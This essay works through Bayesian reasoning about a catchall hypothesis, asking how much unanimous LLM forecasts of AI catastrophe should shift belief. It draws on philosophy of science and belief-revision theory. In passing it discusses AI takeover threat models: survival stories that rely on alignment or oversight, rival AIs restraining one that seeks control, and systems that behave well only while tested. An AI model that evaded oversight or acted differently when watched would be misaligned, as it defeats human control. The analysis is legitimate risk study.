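To judge how often twenty models would agree on a catastrophe that isn't coming, the reader has to consider every way it might not come. People have described some of those futures, such as a narrow escape or a harmless technology, and the catchall contains the rest. The probability of the undescribed futures is already hard to estimate, and applying Bayes' rule also requires an estimate of how likely the models would be to agree in those futures.

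### How the catchall affects the update

As before, C is catastrophe, N is no catastrophe and E is the evidence that the models agree on C. Let A₁ to Aₙ be the described futures without a catastrophe, and K the catchall. Then:

P(E | N) = P(A₁ | N) × P(E | A₁) + … + P(Aₙ | N) × P(E | Aₙ) + P(K | N) × P(E | K)

The last likelihood, P(E | K), is the probability that all twenty models would forecast a catastrophe if the world were heading for a future nobody has described.

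Suppose the reader gives catastrophe a probability of 10%, the described alternatives 60% and the catchall 30%. She thinks the models would agree on catastrophe with probability 0.5 if one is coming and 0.3 if one of the described alternatives is. For the catchall she has no figure, so we can call it x. This gives:

P(E | N) = (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3x) / 0.9 = 0.2 + x/3

P(C | E) = 0.05 / (0.23 + 0.3x)

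| x | Likelihood ratio, C to N | Catastrophe | Described alternatives | Catchall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| 0 | 2.5 | 21.7% | 78.3% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 1.67 | 15.6% | 56.3% | 28.1% |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 12.2% | 43.9% | 43.9% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 10% | 36% | 54% |
| 1 | 0.94 | 9.4% | 34% | 56.6% |

The same agreement can more than double her probability of catastrophe, leave it unchanged or lower it slightly, depending on the catchall's likelihood, which she doesn't know.

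If she leaves out the catchall, she is still assuming a value for x. When she considers only catastrophe and the described alternatives, her odds go from 1:6 to 5:18, a probability of 21.7%. She would get the same result by setting x to 0, which means assuming that the models would never agree on catastrophe in an undescribed future. Any other value of x would give catastrophe a lower probability.

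Agreement lowers the probability of catastrophe only if x is above a break-even value. Writing A for all the described alternatives together, this value is:

P(E | C) + [P(A) / P(K)] × [P(E | C) − P(E | A)] = 0.5 + (0.6 / 0.3) × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.9

An x above 0.9 would mean that the models are almost twice as likely to agree on catastrophe in an undescribed safe future as when a catastrophe is coming. That is hard to believe, so in this example the agreement probably raises the probability of catastrophe, though by an uncertain amount. If the catchall had a probability of 60% and the described alternatives 30%, the break-even value would be only 0.6. If the catchall had less than about 26%, no value of x could make the agreement count against catastrophe.

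### How much probability to leave for the catchall

Savage had proposed completing the list with "something else". In the exchange reprinted in *The “catch-all” factor* (Barnard, 2015), he said this was workable only if people could tell themselves in good faith that "something else" is rather improbable. The table keeps the reader's other assumptions and changes only how she divides the 90% between the catchall and the described alternatives.

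| Probability of the catchall | Catastrophe after the update if x = 0 | If x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 15.8% | 15.3% |
| 10% | 17.2% | 12.8% |
| 30% | 21.7% | 9.4% |
| 60% | 35.7% | 6.8% |

She can ignore x at 1%, but a small catchall is safe to ignore only if the described hypotheses explain the evidence reasonably well. Wenmackers and Romeijn imagine a food inspector who tests five restaurant dishes for salmonella. The inspector assumes each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five tests come back positive. This would happen only about once in 3,000 times even in a careless kitchen, so the inspector begins to wonder whether something has contaminated her test strips.

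If she had started with 50% for a careful kitchen, 49.9% for a careless one and 0.1% for contaminated strips that always give a positive result, she would now give contaminated strips a probability of 86%. All five tests agree, and the best explanation is one she wasn't considering when she ordered the food. A unanimous ensemble can also favor an explanation the reader hadn't considered if they treat its models as independent, because the models' agreement is then very improbable under every hypothesis on the reader's list.

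The philosopher Abner Shimony, who named the catchall hypothesis in 1970, didn't think it improbable. As Salmon explains in *Rationality and Objectivity in Science or Tom Kuhn Meets Tom Bayes*, Shimony reasoned that serious hypotheses by serious scientists deserve more than a negligible probability because some have succeeded. But science is difficult and often frustrating, so their probability should still be fairly low, which leaves a fairly high probability that nobody has yet thought of the right answer.

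According to Wenmackers and Romeijn, Shimony also suggested giving the catchall no numerical prior. The reader has already given 10% to catastrophe and 60% to the described alternatives, so the catchall must get the remaining 30%. To leave the catchall without a number, she would have to give up the other two numbers and keep only their ratio, 1:6.

In 2006 the philosopher Kyle Stanford used the history of science to argue that "unconceived alternatives" are common. Scientists often support a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if the right theory is among those they consider. Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that their successors took seriously, so today's scientists are probably missing some too. This is a reason to give the catchall a large probability, but it doesn't bear directly on x. His argument is also about theories of nature,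 and people might be better or worse at listing the possible outcomes of a technology.

### Why Salmon calls the likelihood intractable

Salmon (1990), in *The Appraisal of Theories*, calls the likelihood of evidence given the catchall "utterly intractable". The catchall is the claim that one of the theories nobody has thought of is true, so finding this likelihood would mean predicting the future history of science. The likelihood is an average over all of those theories, so we can't work it out just from knowing that some of them would make the evidence certain.

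His example of Venus shows how much an omitted theory can matter. Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus goes through phases ranging from a thin crescent to an almost full disc. These phases were certain if the planets orbit the Sun, as Copernicus held, and impossible in Ptolemy's system. Anyone who compared only those two systems would have concluded that Copernicus was certainly right. But Tycho Brahe's system, in which the Sun orbits the Earth and the other planets orbit the Sun, predicts the same phases. It also explained why astronomers couldn't detect any yearly shift in the positions of the stars, which Copernicus could explain only by placing the stars enormously far away.

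Sometimes every available theory is wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists argued over whether light consists of waves or particles, and hardly considered how probable their observations would be if it was neither. In the 1830s, neither theory could explain why narrow dark lines appear in the spectrum of sunlight that has passed through certain gases. Salmon remarks that, with hindsight, the catchall was looking very strong at that point, since the explanation eventually came from physics nobody had yet imagined.

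Salmon concludes that scientists should compare only the theories they have. This comparison leaves out the catchall. In the reader's case, the odds of catastrophe against the described alternatives are then 5:18 whatever x is. This suits a scientist who has to choose a theory to work with, because the catchall isn't a specific theory that anyone could use. But the reader wants to know how probable a catastrophe is, so she still has to count the catchall.

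Salmon's argument is weaker for forecasts than for theories. An undiscovered theory of light might imply anything about dark lines, but any future, whether a catastrophe or something nobody has described, can be linked to today's forecasts only through present facts. If the models repeat published arguments, they will agree equally often whatever happens, and x equals the other likelihoods. If they respond to real signs of danger, x depends on whether those signs would also be present in an undescribed safe future. The signs might all be present if something unforeseen rescues people at the last moment, and largely absent if the danger was never real.

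It is therefore reasonable to expect x to be near the likelihoods of the described futures, perhaps between 0.3 and 0.5. In the example, the reader's updated probability of catastrophe would then be between 13.2% and 15.6%. Someone could fairly object that she has only assumed that the unknown futures resemble the known ones.

### What happens when someone describes a new alternative

A catchall shrinks as people think of new hypotheses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives the example of a newly discovered disease, which moves out of the catchall and becomes an explicit possible cause of patients' symptoms. The philosopher John Earman described this in 1992 as "shaving off" new theories from the catchall. According to Wenmackers and Romeijn, he pictured the catchall as a store of probability for theories nobody has thought of yet. Each new theory takes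 its probability from this store, leaving the probabilities of older theories unchanged.

Suppose that, after updating with an x of 0.3, the reader puts catastrophe at 15.6%. Somebody then describes a new way in which humanity might avoid catastrophe. Judging it as if she had thought of it at the start, she takes 10 points for it from the catchall's 30%. She also realises that the models would agree on catastrophe with probability 0.6 in a world heading for this future. If she keeps 0.3 for the remaining catchall, her probability of catastrophe is now:

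0.05 / (0.05 + 0.18 + 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 14.3%

Her estimate falls although the models' outputs haven't changed, because she now sees that the models could easily have agreed even if nothing terrible were going to happen. So a better description of the alternatives can change how strongly old evidence supports a hypothesis.

One of Earman's objections to shaving was that it gives later theories smaller and smaller probabilities just because they are late. If each new future gets a third of what is left in a 30% catchall, the first gets 10% and the tenth about 0.26%, even if the tenth is the most plausible. He also thought that shaving misdescribes scientific revolutions, in which a radically new theory appears. Someone who discovered that researchers had misunderstood what makes AI dangerous would presumably want to revise the probabilities of the old futures too, not just give the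 new one a share of the catchall.

### Survival stories for AI

The same difficulty comes up when people calculate the risk from AI. Most such calculations list the steps that lead to a catastrophe. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, instead list the ways in which humanity could survive, and for each they give a reason for doubt:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. But AI has improved quickly, and talent and money continue to pour into it.
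- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans research into extremely powerful AI. But the whole world would have to agree, while each company or country would like the benefits for itself.
- **Alignment:** AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals prevent it from destroying humanity. But resources are scarce and humans will try to control AI, so its goals are likely to conflict with theirs.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable AI systems that have the goal of destroying humanity. But ever more powerful systems require ever more reliable safety measures.

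Humanity survives if any one of the four succeeds. The probability of doom is therefore the chance that the first fails, multiplied by the chance that the second fails if the first has failed, and so on through all four. If each of these chances is 50%, the probability of doom is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Doom here includes extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It excludes a future in which AI holds political power but leaves people a good deal of personal freedom, so it is narrower than existential catastrophe as Kauk's question defines it.

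Cappelen and colleagues argue that nobody can rule out a significant risk without unreasonable confidence in these stories. Someone who considers all four equally likely to succeed would need to give each a 68% chance to get the risk down to 1%. But the required confidence depends on the number of stories. Adding a fifth with a 50% chance of success would lower the chance needed for each of the other four to 62%.

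The philosopher Leonard Dung objects in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* that the calculation overestimates the risk if the list leaves out a way to survive. His example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of which have goals that conflict with human ones. The systems keep getting more powerful, so there is no plateau, and they aren't aligned. Humanity survives because if one system tried to take control, the others might stop it. Similarly, Dung says, no human has yet caused an existential catastrophe because no single person is capable of it and large groups find it hard to coordinate.

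Cappelen and colleagues count such worlds as cases of oversight. Dung replies that this is at least an unusual kind of oversight, since people may be unable to detect or disable anything. More importantly, he argues that if nobody had rival AI systems in mind when estimating the chance that oversight succeeds, the estimate is too low, even if the definition of oversight includes them.

Adding a fifth entry for "all other stories" would make the list complete by definition. Dung thinks this doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can estimate the probability of a collection of scenarios without some concrete idea of what is in it.

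That is too strong as a general rule. A hospital with good records can estimate how often a patient's symptoms have a cause that wasn't on the doctors' original list, without knowing what the next such cause will be. But the hospital has seen thousands of patients, and humanity has no record of encountering extremely powerful AI before. The reader could look at how often past lists of possible outcomes for other technologies left out what happened, but she would have to decide which technologies are similar enough to count.

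Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, gives some reasons to expect such lists to be poor. Engineers developed the steam engine mainly to pump water out of mines, and Bell Laboratories at first declined to apply for a patent on the laser because it saw no use for lasers in telephony. He then shows how much the catchall can change the result. If the catchall, like each of the four named stories, has a 50% chance of failing, the probability of doom falls from 6.25% to 3.125%. If it contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance of failing, the probability falls to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving the catchall a number or even a range, and probably none for the probability of doom either.

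His numbers don't quite establish this. Someone who gave the whole catchall a 50% chance of success, then learned that it contained four stories, could keep that 50% by giving each story about a 16% chance of succeeding if the ones before it fail. The risk would stay at 3.125%. It drops to 0.39% in his calculation because he gives each story its own 50% chance. If the other four estimates are right, the catchall can't push the risk above 6.25%.

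Those four estimates aren't secure either, as Grossi shows by dividing the named stories more finely. Suppose half the ways of overseeing AI depend on aligned AI to do the watching. If alignment fails, those methods fail too, and oversight has a 25% chance of success instead of 50%. The risk rises to 9.4%, an increase of half, though Grossi describes it as roughly a third. If he divides oversight into three equally likely kinds, one of which depends on a successful ban on research, the risk rises to 10.4%. Answers based on the same professed ignorance now range from 0.39% to 10.4%, a factor of about 27.

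Grossi also points out that nobody knows how the undescribed stories relate to the described ones. Even the described ones can interfere with each other. In one of his scenarios, an attempt at a cultural plateau makes oversight less likely to work. A frightening accident leads governments to push for a ban, and money for AI research dries up. Powerful AI arrives anyway, mostly by improving itself, and people have only outdated methods to control it.

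Dung and Grossi address how probable the undescribed futures are. The reader needs that probability to weight the last term in her average, but even an exact figure wouldn't give her x. Dung notes that people who list the ways AI could destroy humanity can also miss some, which makes their estimates too low. C includes every catastrophe, described or not, so P(E | C), the other likelihood in her calculation, is also an average with an undescribed part.

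Suppose that x is 0.3 and that 7 points of her 10% come from described catastrophes, before which the models would agree with probability 0.6, and 3 points from undescribed ones. Her probability of catastrophe then rises to 13.5% if the models would never agree before an undescribed catastrophe, and to 21.1% if they always would. Her original 0.5 for P(E | C) therefore included a guess about how likely the models are to agree before an undescribed catastrophe.

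### Four causes and no "other"

In Kauk's study, 88% of the LLMs' answers at default settings named rogue AI as the most likely main cause, but the question listed only four causes and no catchall. An LLM could not choose a fifth cause, even if it assigned that cause a higher probability than any of the four.

Suppose one LLM assigns a 90% probability to rogue AI being the main cause of a catastrophe, if one happens. Another assigns 30% to rogue AI, 10% to the other three listed options combined, and 60% to causes not on the list. Both would choose rogue AI from the list. An ensemble of models like the second would therefore produce the same result as an ensemble of models like the first, even though every model in it would rate an unlisted cause as more likely than not.

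One plausible candidate for a fifth cause is gradual economic disempowerment, which Cappelen and colleagues mention as a way AI might destroy humanity. People might hand over their decisions to AI little by little because it is convenient, with no race, accident or rogue system involved. It isn't clear which of the four options an LLM should choose to represent that outcome.

The LLMs' near-unanimous choice of rogue AI could even make an unlisted cause more probable. Suppose someone thinks that, if a catastrophe is coming, its main cause has a 40% chance of being rogue AI, a 30% chance of being one of the other three options, and a 30% chance of being something unlisted. She expects the LLMs to agree on rogue AI with 60% probability if that is the true cause and 20% if it is one of the other three. How their agreement changes the probability of an unlisted cause then depends on how likely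 they would be to agree on rogue AI if the true cause were unlisted.

| Main cause | Before | If that likelihood is 0.2 | If it is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue AI | 40% | 67% | 50% |
| One of the other three | 30% | 17% | 12.5% |
| Something unlisted | 30% | 17% | 37.5% |

In both cases, the odds of rogue AI against the other three listed causes rise from 4:3 to 4:1. The agreement supports rogue AI over those three, provided the LLMs' choices carry any information about causes. The study wasn't designed to measure the likelihood needed to compare rogue AI with an unlisted cause.

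Adding an "other" option would help, but an LLM that has learned mostly from discussions of the four listed causes might rarely choose it, even if those discussions overlook something important. Researchers could also let the LLMs name causes in their own words, or add a fully described fifth cause and see how many answers it gets. If gradual disempowerment drew a third of the answers away from rogue AI, the original 88% would mainly reflect which causes were on the list.

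### When the argument behind an estimate is flawed

A forecast can also go wrong because of an undiscovered flaw in its reasoning. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A now means that the argument is sound, the overall probability is:

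P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall risk is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the most likely explanation would be that the report's argument was flawed.

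Ord and colleagues think that a one in a thousand chance of a flaw is optimistic. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the leading journals, and a paper can be seriously flawed without being retracted. They distinguish mistakes in the calculation, the model and the underlying theory. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers expected the bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin estimated from the Earth's heat loss that it was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody at the time knew about radioactivity, which generates heat inside the Earth, so Kelvin couldn't have included the right model in any list of rivals.

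Correcting a flaw doesn't always raise the estimated risk. Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, physicists calculated that the chance it would produce a dangerous form of matter was below two in a billion per year. A common argument for collider safety was that natural collisions of the same kind have never destroyed the Earth. Five years after the collider opened, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that nobody would be around to observe a destroyed Earth, so its survival is weak evidence. Their corrected analysis put the risk even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

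Ord and colleagues add that their adjustment hardly matters when the stated risk is moderately high, and might turn 10% into 10.001%. That holds for arguments about as reliable as a good scientific paper. The arguments behind estimates of AI catastrophe are much less reliable, and the table shows how a stated 10% changes when a flaw is more likely.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Overall risk if a flawed argument leaves a 1% risk | If it leaves a 50% risk |
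|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.99% | 10.04% |
| 10% | 9.1% | 14% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 30% |

If the argument has an even chance of being flawed, the reader's answer depends more on P(X | not A) than on the 10%. Ord and colleagues say that in the collider debate we have very little idea what value to give this probability, for much the same reason Salmon gives for the catchall. "The argument is flawed" covers every possible mistake, including those nobody has thought of, and leaves open what is true instead.

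A second, independent argument can reduce this problem. If two such arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed, there is only a 1% chance that both are. A 2008 safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, used a series of backup arguments to address the fear that it might create a dangerous black hole. It argued that any black holes would decay almost at once. If they didn't, known physics suggested they would keep their electric charge, and then natural collisions would already have revealed the danger. If that was wrong too, the survival of dense stars showed that black holes able to destroy the Earth quickly don't form this way. But if twenty AI models all rely on one argument that has a 10% chance of being flawed, there is still a 10% chance that all twenty rely on a flawed argument.

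## Ways to update when the catchall's likelihood is not fixed

The reader still has no figure for x, the probability that all twenty models would forecast a catastrophe if the world were heading for a safe future nobody has described. Philosophers, economists and risk analysts have proposed ways to reason without one, but most of these methods give her a weaker conclusion than the single updated probability she wanted.

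### Comparing only the described hypotheses

Salmon recommends comparing only the theories people already have, which removes both the catchall's prior and its likelihood from the calculation. The reader's odds of catastrophe against the described alternatives then go from 1:6 to 5:18 for any value of x.

Salmon turns this into a rule for choosing between theories. A scientist should switch to a rival theory only when the likelihood ratio in its favour is greater than her prior odds against it. The reader first thought the described alternatives were six times as probable as catastrophe. The models' agreement favours catastrophe over these alternatives by only 5 to 3, so she should still consider them more probable.

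The rule is most useful when evidence accumulates. In one of Salmon's examples, a scientist considers a fair coin ten times as plausible as a biased one, and 63 of 100 tosses come up heads. This result is about 30 times as probable if the coin has a 63% chance of heads as if it is fair, so the biased coin is now three times as probable as the fair one. If 500 tosses give the same proportion of heads, the likelihood ratio is about 27 million and the prior odds hardly matter. Forecasts from related models don't accumulate like this, because another LLM trained on the same text doesn't add independent evidence the way another toss does.

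Salmon also suggests adding a "plausible scenario" to a hypothesis that has no clear likelihood, in order to give it one. The combined hypothesis has a lower prior than the original. Suppose the reader gives 40% to futures in which people keep control of AI, but doesn't know how often the models would forecast a catastrophe in them. She adds the claim that people only just keep control, which she thinks is true in a quarter of those futures. The combined hypothesis then has a prior of 10%, the same as catastrophe. If she thinks the models are equally likely to agree before either outcome, the two remain equally probable after the update.

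Salmon acknowledges that his formulas "furnish only comparative evaluations". Odds of 5:18 imply a 21.7% probability of catastrophe if the catchall's probability is zero, but only 2% if the catchall's is about 91%. The comparison also requires a likelihood for catastrophe, and the reader's figure of 0.5 includes a guess about undescribed catastrophes. She can avoid that guess by comparing only the described catastrophes with the described alternatives. If the described catastrophes have a prior of 7% and a likelihood of 0.6, the odds go from 7:60 to 14:60.

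Salmon meant his approach to connect Bayesian reasoning with the historian Thomas Kuhn's view that scientists always choose between rival theories. *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (2021) criticizes such attempts, arguing that Bayesians reconstruct problems without solving them. This criticism is too harsh if the problem is which of two theories to work with, but fair if a government has to decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe.

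### Putting bounds on x

A reader who can't give a single value for x may still be willing to give a range. Wenmackers and Romeijn allow for this by describing the catchall with a set of probability functions instead of a single one. A higher x always means a lower updated probability of catastrophe, so the reader only has to calculate that probability at the two ends of her range.

Suppose she thinks x is between 0.1 and 0.8. If the catchall has a prior of 30%, her probability of catastrophe after the update is between 10.6% and 19.2%. Both figures are above her original 10%, so even without knowing x she can say that the agreement is evidence for catastrophe. She can tell the direction of the update whenever the whole range lies on one side of the break-even value, which is 0.9 in this example.

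The catchall's prior is uncertain too. The table keeps catastrophe at 10% and divides the other 90% in different ways.

| Catchall before the update | Described alternatives before the update | Catastrophe after it if x = 0.1 | If x = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 17.9% | 11.9% |
| 30% | 60% | 19.2% | 10.6% |
| 40% | 50% | 20.8% | 9.6% |

If the catchall's prior can be anything from 20% to 40%, the result ranges from 9.6% to 20.8%, and she can no longer be sure which direction to update. If x is no higher than 0.8, she can be sure only when the catchall's prior is below 36%.

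More evidence can widen the range. Suppose a second ensemble also agrees on catastrophe, with the same likelihoods as the first and independent of it under each hypothesis. With the catchall back at 30%, the probability of catastrophe is now between 9.2% and 30.5%, a wider range that includes values below 10%. If x is 0.8, each unanimous forecast favours the catchall over catastrophe by 8 to 5. The first forecast still raises the probability of catastrophe slightly, because it takes so much probability from the described alternatives. The second lowers the probability of catastrophe because those alternatives have less probability left to lose.

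The main objection to this method is that the ends of the range are also guesses. If the reader can't justify an x of 0.3, she may not be able to rule out 0.05 or 0.95 either. Only the full range from 0 to 1 avoids this objection, and it gives a result between 9.4% and 21.7%.

Even a wide range may be enough to make a decision. The $1 billion restriction in the policy example was worth its cost at any probability of catastrophe above 1%, so the reader can judge it without knowing more about x. If it cost $15 billion, the threshold would be 15%, and the answer would depend on where in the range the true value lies.

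### Adding hypotheses as people think of them

Wenmackers and Romeijn's open-minded Bayesianism treats the catchall mainly as a reminder that the list of hypotheses is incomplete. In the version they recommend, the reader is normally "silent" about the catchall, meaning that she gives it no numbers and all her probabilities are conditional on one of the described hypotheses being true. When someone states a new hypothesis, she becomes "vocal". She gives the new hypothesis the prior she would have given it at the start, works out how probable it makes the evidence she already has, and rescales the other probabilities to make room for it, after which she is silent again.

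In the restaurant example, if the inspector first considers a careful and a careless kitchen equally probable, five positive tests make the careless one about three million times as probable as the careful one. If she then adds contaminated test strips as a third explanation with the same prior as the other two, contamination is 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen, but the odds between the two kitchens don't change.

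Our reader would start with a probability of 1/7, or 14.3%, that a catastrophe is coming if one of the described futures is. The models' agreement raises it to 21.7%. She would get the same figure by ignoring the catchall, but now she is stating it as a conditional probability. Somebody then describes a new safe future in which the models would agree on catastrophe with probability 0.6. If she considers it as plausible at the start as catastrophe, the weights of catastrophe, the old alternatives and the new one are:

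(10 × 0.5) : (60 × 0.3) : (10 × 0.6) = 5 : 18 : 6

Her conditional probability of catastrophe falls to 5/29, or 17.2%. The odds of catastrophe against the old alternatives are still 5:18.

This approach avoids Earman's complaint that theories get smaller priors just because they come later. The catchall has no fixed amount of probability to run out, so the tenth new future can start out as plausible as the first. However, the approach never gives the reader an unconditional probability. Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this, and say that people can use their framework to decide what to believe only if they temporarily suppose that the truth is among the theories under consideration. A reader who doubts that it is can't work out from a conditional 17.2% how worried to be.

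Ordinary Bayesians who give the true hypothesis some probability can expect their predictions to match its predictions more and more closely as data accumulate. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that Wenmackers and Romeijn's method doesn't preserve this guarantee. People could keep proposing false hypotheses that fit the past data perfectly, and each one would get credit for that fit.

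A repaired version restores a form of the guarantee by giving new hypotheses no credit for fitting old evidence. It sets a new hypothesis's likelihood for past data equal to the probability the person had already given those data. For the reader, that likelihood is 0.23/0.7, or about 0.33, instead of 0.6, so her conditional probability of catastrophe falls only to 19.0%. The repair makes it harder for a story invented to fit the forecasts to gain probability. But if the new future really would have made the models' agreement likely, the repair makes her ignore that relevant information.

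A guarantee about what happens as data accumulate also doesn't help much with a question that may be answered only once. The danger of tailored stories remains, because people can always invent a safe future in which twenty models would have forecast catastrophe.

### When a new possibility changes the old ones

In *Reverse Bayesianism*, the economists Karni and Vierø (2010) also rescale old hypotheses without changing the odds between them, a rule they derive from assumptions about how people choose. A new possibility takes probability from the old ones in proportion to what each had. This reverses ordinary Bayesian updating, in which evidence rules out some possibilities and the remaining ones absorb the lost probability in proportion.

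One of Karni and Vierø's examples is Columbus, who could plan for sinking, turning back or reaching India, but not for finding a new continent. Suppose a crew member gave those first three outcomes probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. If he then thought of finding an unknown continent and gave it 10%, the others would fall proportionally, to 18%, 27% and 45%.

Karni and Vierø define a possible state of the world by what each available action would lead to, so one new outcome can add many states. If a government can either restrict AI or not, and each choice leads either to catastrophe or to safety, there are four states. Adding a peaceful loss of control as a third outcome makes nine. Reverse Bayesianism preserves the odds among the original four, but it doesn't determine how much probability the five new states should get.

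Steele and Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* that Reverse Bayesianism isn't a general requirement of rationality. They distinguish two ways of becoming aware of something. Someone wondering which film a cinema is showing might realise that French and German films can use easy or difficult language, which divides the possibilities she already had. Or she might realise that the film could be a drama when she had considered only thrillers and comedies, which adds new possibilities. Reverse Bayesianism seems sensible in both cases, because neither discovery changes how likely a German film is relative to a French one.

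But sometimes a new possibility is relevant to the old ones. Suppose someone gives 60% to futures in which people oversee AI successfully, 30% to futures in which AI stays too weak to be dangerous, and 10% to catastrophe. It then occurs to her for the first time that AI systems might behave well only while people are testing them. Under reverse Bayesianism, she should keep successful oversight six times as probable as catastrophe. But she chose 60% assuming the tests would work, so she might reasonably move 20 percentage points from oversight to catastrophe, making oversight only 4/3 times as probable as catastrophe.

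A defender of the rule could reply that the person has learned two things, a new possibility and a weakness in her earlier reasoning, and that the rule covers only the first. Steele and Stefánsson think there is no clear way to separate the two, because becoming aware of new possibilities changes how she understands the old ones. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to other counterexamples by dividing the process into two stages, in which we first need an account of how someone's view of what is possible changes, and then a rule for extending her beliefs to the new possibilities.

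Schipper (2025) considers a person who has several sets of prior probabilities and uses the one she trusts most. Suppose she has 51% confidence in one set and 49% in another. Becoming aware of a new possibility can change which set she trusts most, and the odds she states may then jump. She may not look like a reverse Bayesian even if she applied the reverse Bayesian rule to every set.

In forecasts of AI catastrophe, a new scenario may therefore take some probability from the catchall and also show the reader that she misunderstood the futures already on her list. She would then have to reconsider how likely the models are to agree in each of them. Karni and Vierø (2016) extend their theory to people who expect to discover consequences they can't yet imagine, and represent how likely those people think such a discovery is. This could help the reader choose a prior for the catchall, but she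 would still need a value for x.

### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

The methods so far all use probabilities. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends Dempster–Shafer theory, which doesn't require people to divide all their confidence between catastrophe and no catastrophe.

In Lohn's example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6, since at least one side has a star, and at most 4/6, since at least two don't. In this theory, the first figure is the "Belief" in a star, which measures the evidence for it. The second is its "Plausibility", which is 1 minus the evidence against it. The gap between them represents ignorance. Someone who needed a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible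 sides has a star.

Lohn writes an expert's opinion about AI catastrophe as three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that there will be a catastrophe, certainty that there won't be, and ignorance. The Belief in catastrophe is the first number, and the Plausibility is the first plus the third. Lohn converts the three numbers into a probability by dividing the first by the sum of the first two, so very different opinions can give the same probability. An expert who claims to know everything relevant, with [0.25, 0.75, 0], and one who claims to know almost nothing, with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], both get 25%.

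This conversion, like the 1/3 for the die, assumes that what the expert doesn't know resembles what she does know. It fails when all of her evidence points the same way. For example, an expert whose opinion is [0.1, 0, 0.9] has a little evidence for catastrophe and none against it, yet she would have to state a probability of 100%.

The catchall, as the reader uses the term, contains only safe futures, so any confidence she places in it counts against catastrophe. Ignorance in Dempster–Shafer theory is different because it counts neither for nor against catastrophe.

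Lohn gives separate methods for combining experts who bring new evidence and experts who have assessed the same evidence. Consider two experts with opinions of [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. If they are independent, we multiply each number in the first opinion by each number in the second. The products that support catastrophe are those in which both experts support it, or one supports it and the other is ignorant:

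(0.045 × 0.06) + (0.045 × 0.7) + (0.7 × 0.06) ≈ 0.076

The conflict between the two experts is about 0.026, the sum of the products in which one supports catastrophe and the other opposes it. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales everything else, which gives a Belief of 0.078. Yager's rule adds the conflict to ignorance and leaves the Belief at 0.076. Under both rules, the combined Belief is higher than either expert's, because each has evidence the other lacks.

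If the two experts formed their opinions by reading the same articles, Lohn uses logarithmic pooling, which works much like an average. The Belief is then 0.052, between the two experts' figures. The difference between 0.078 and 0.052 is small, but with twenty models the difference can be very large. The table assumes that all twenty have the same opinion and uses Dempster's rule for the independent models.

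| Opinion of each model | Belief and Plausibility if the 20 are independent | If they assessed the same text |
|---|---|---|
| [0.1, 0, 0.9] | 88% and 100% | 10% and 100% |
| [0.1, 0.1, 0.8] | 48% and 52% | 10% and 90% |
| [0.1, 0.9, 0] | both almost 0% | both 10% |

In the first row, each model provides a little evidence for catastrophe and none against it, so twenty independent models add up to a strong case. In the last row, each model gives a 90% probability of no catastrophe, and twenty such independent forecasts almost rule catastrophe out. With no ignorance, Dempster's rule gives the same answer as Bayes' rule starting from even odds. The right-hand column is a better guide for LLMs because their training texts overlap so much.

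Lohn concedes that the rules can give strange results and that no single rule is always best. Suppose one expert assigns 99% to extinction and 1% to permanent disempowerment, while another assigns 99% to safety and 1% to disempowerment. Dempster's rule makes disempowerment certain because it is the only outcome both consider possible, even though each thought it very unlikely. Yager's rule instead assigns 99.99% to ignorance, which is more sensible but not very useful.

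The report's practical advice is to also ask experts how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is. Researchers could easily ask LLMs the same questions. The answers might show whether a model's forecast of 10% reflects strong evidence on both sides or hardly any evidence. But as Lohn says, they would still be attempts to quantify the unknowable. A model that repeats other people's probabilities could also repeat their claims about the strength of the evidence.

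### Dung's upper and lower bounds

Dung proposes calculating the risk twice, once from survival stories and once from "destruction stories", which describe ways AI could destroy humanity. Any list of stories is probably incomplete, so the first calculation should give too high a risk and the second too low a risk. The true risk should lie between the two results.

Suppose someone gives each of Cappelen and colleagues' four survival stories a 50% chance and takes the resulting 6.25% as her upper bound on the risk. She also gives 3% to a takeover by misaligned AI and 1% to a disaster caused by deliberate misuse without a takeover. These add up to a lower bound of 4%, so she can conclude that the risk is between 4% and 6.25% without estimating the probability of the stories she hasn't thought of.

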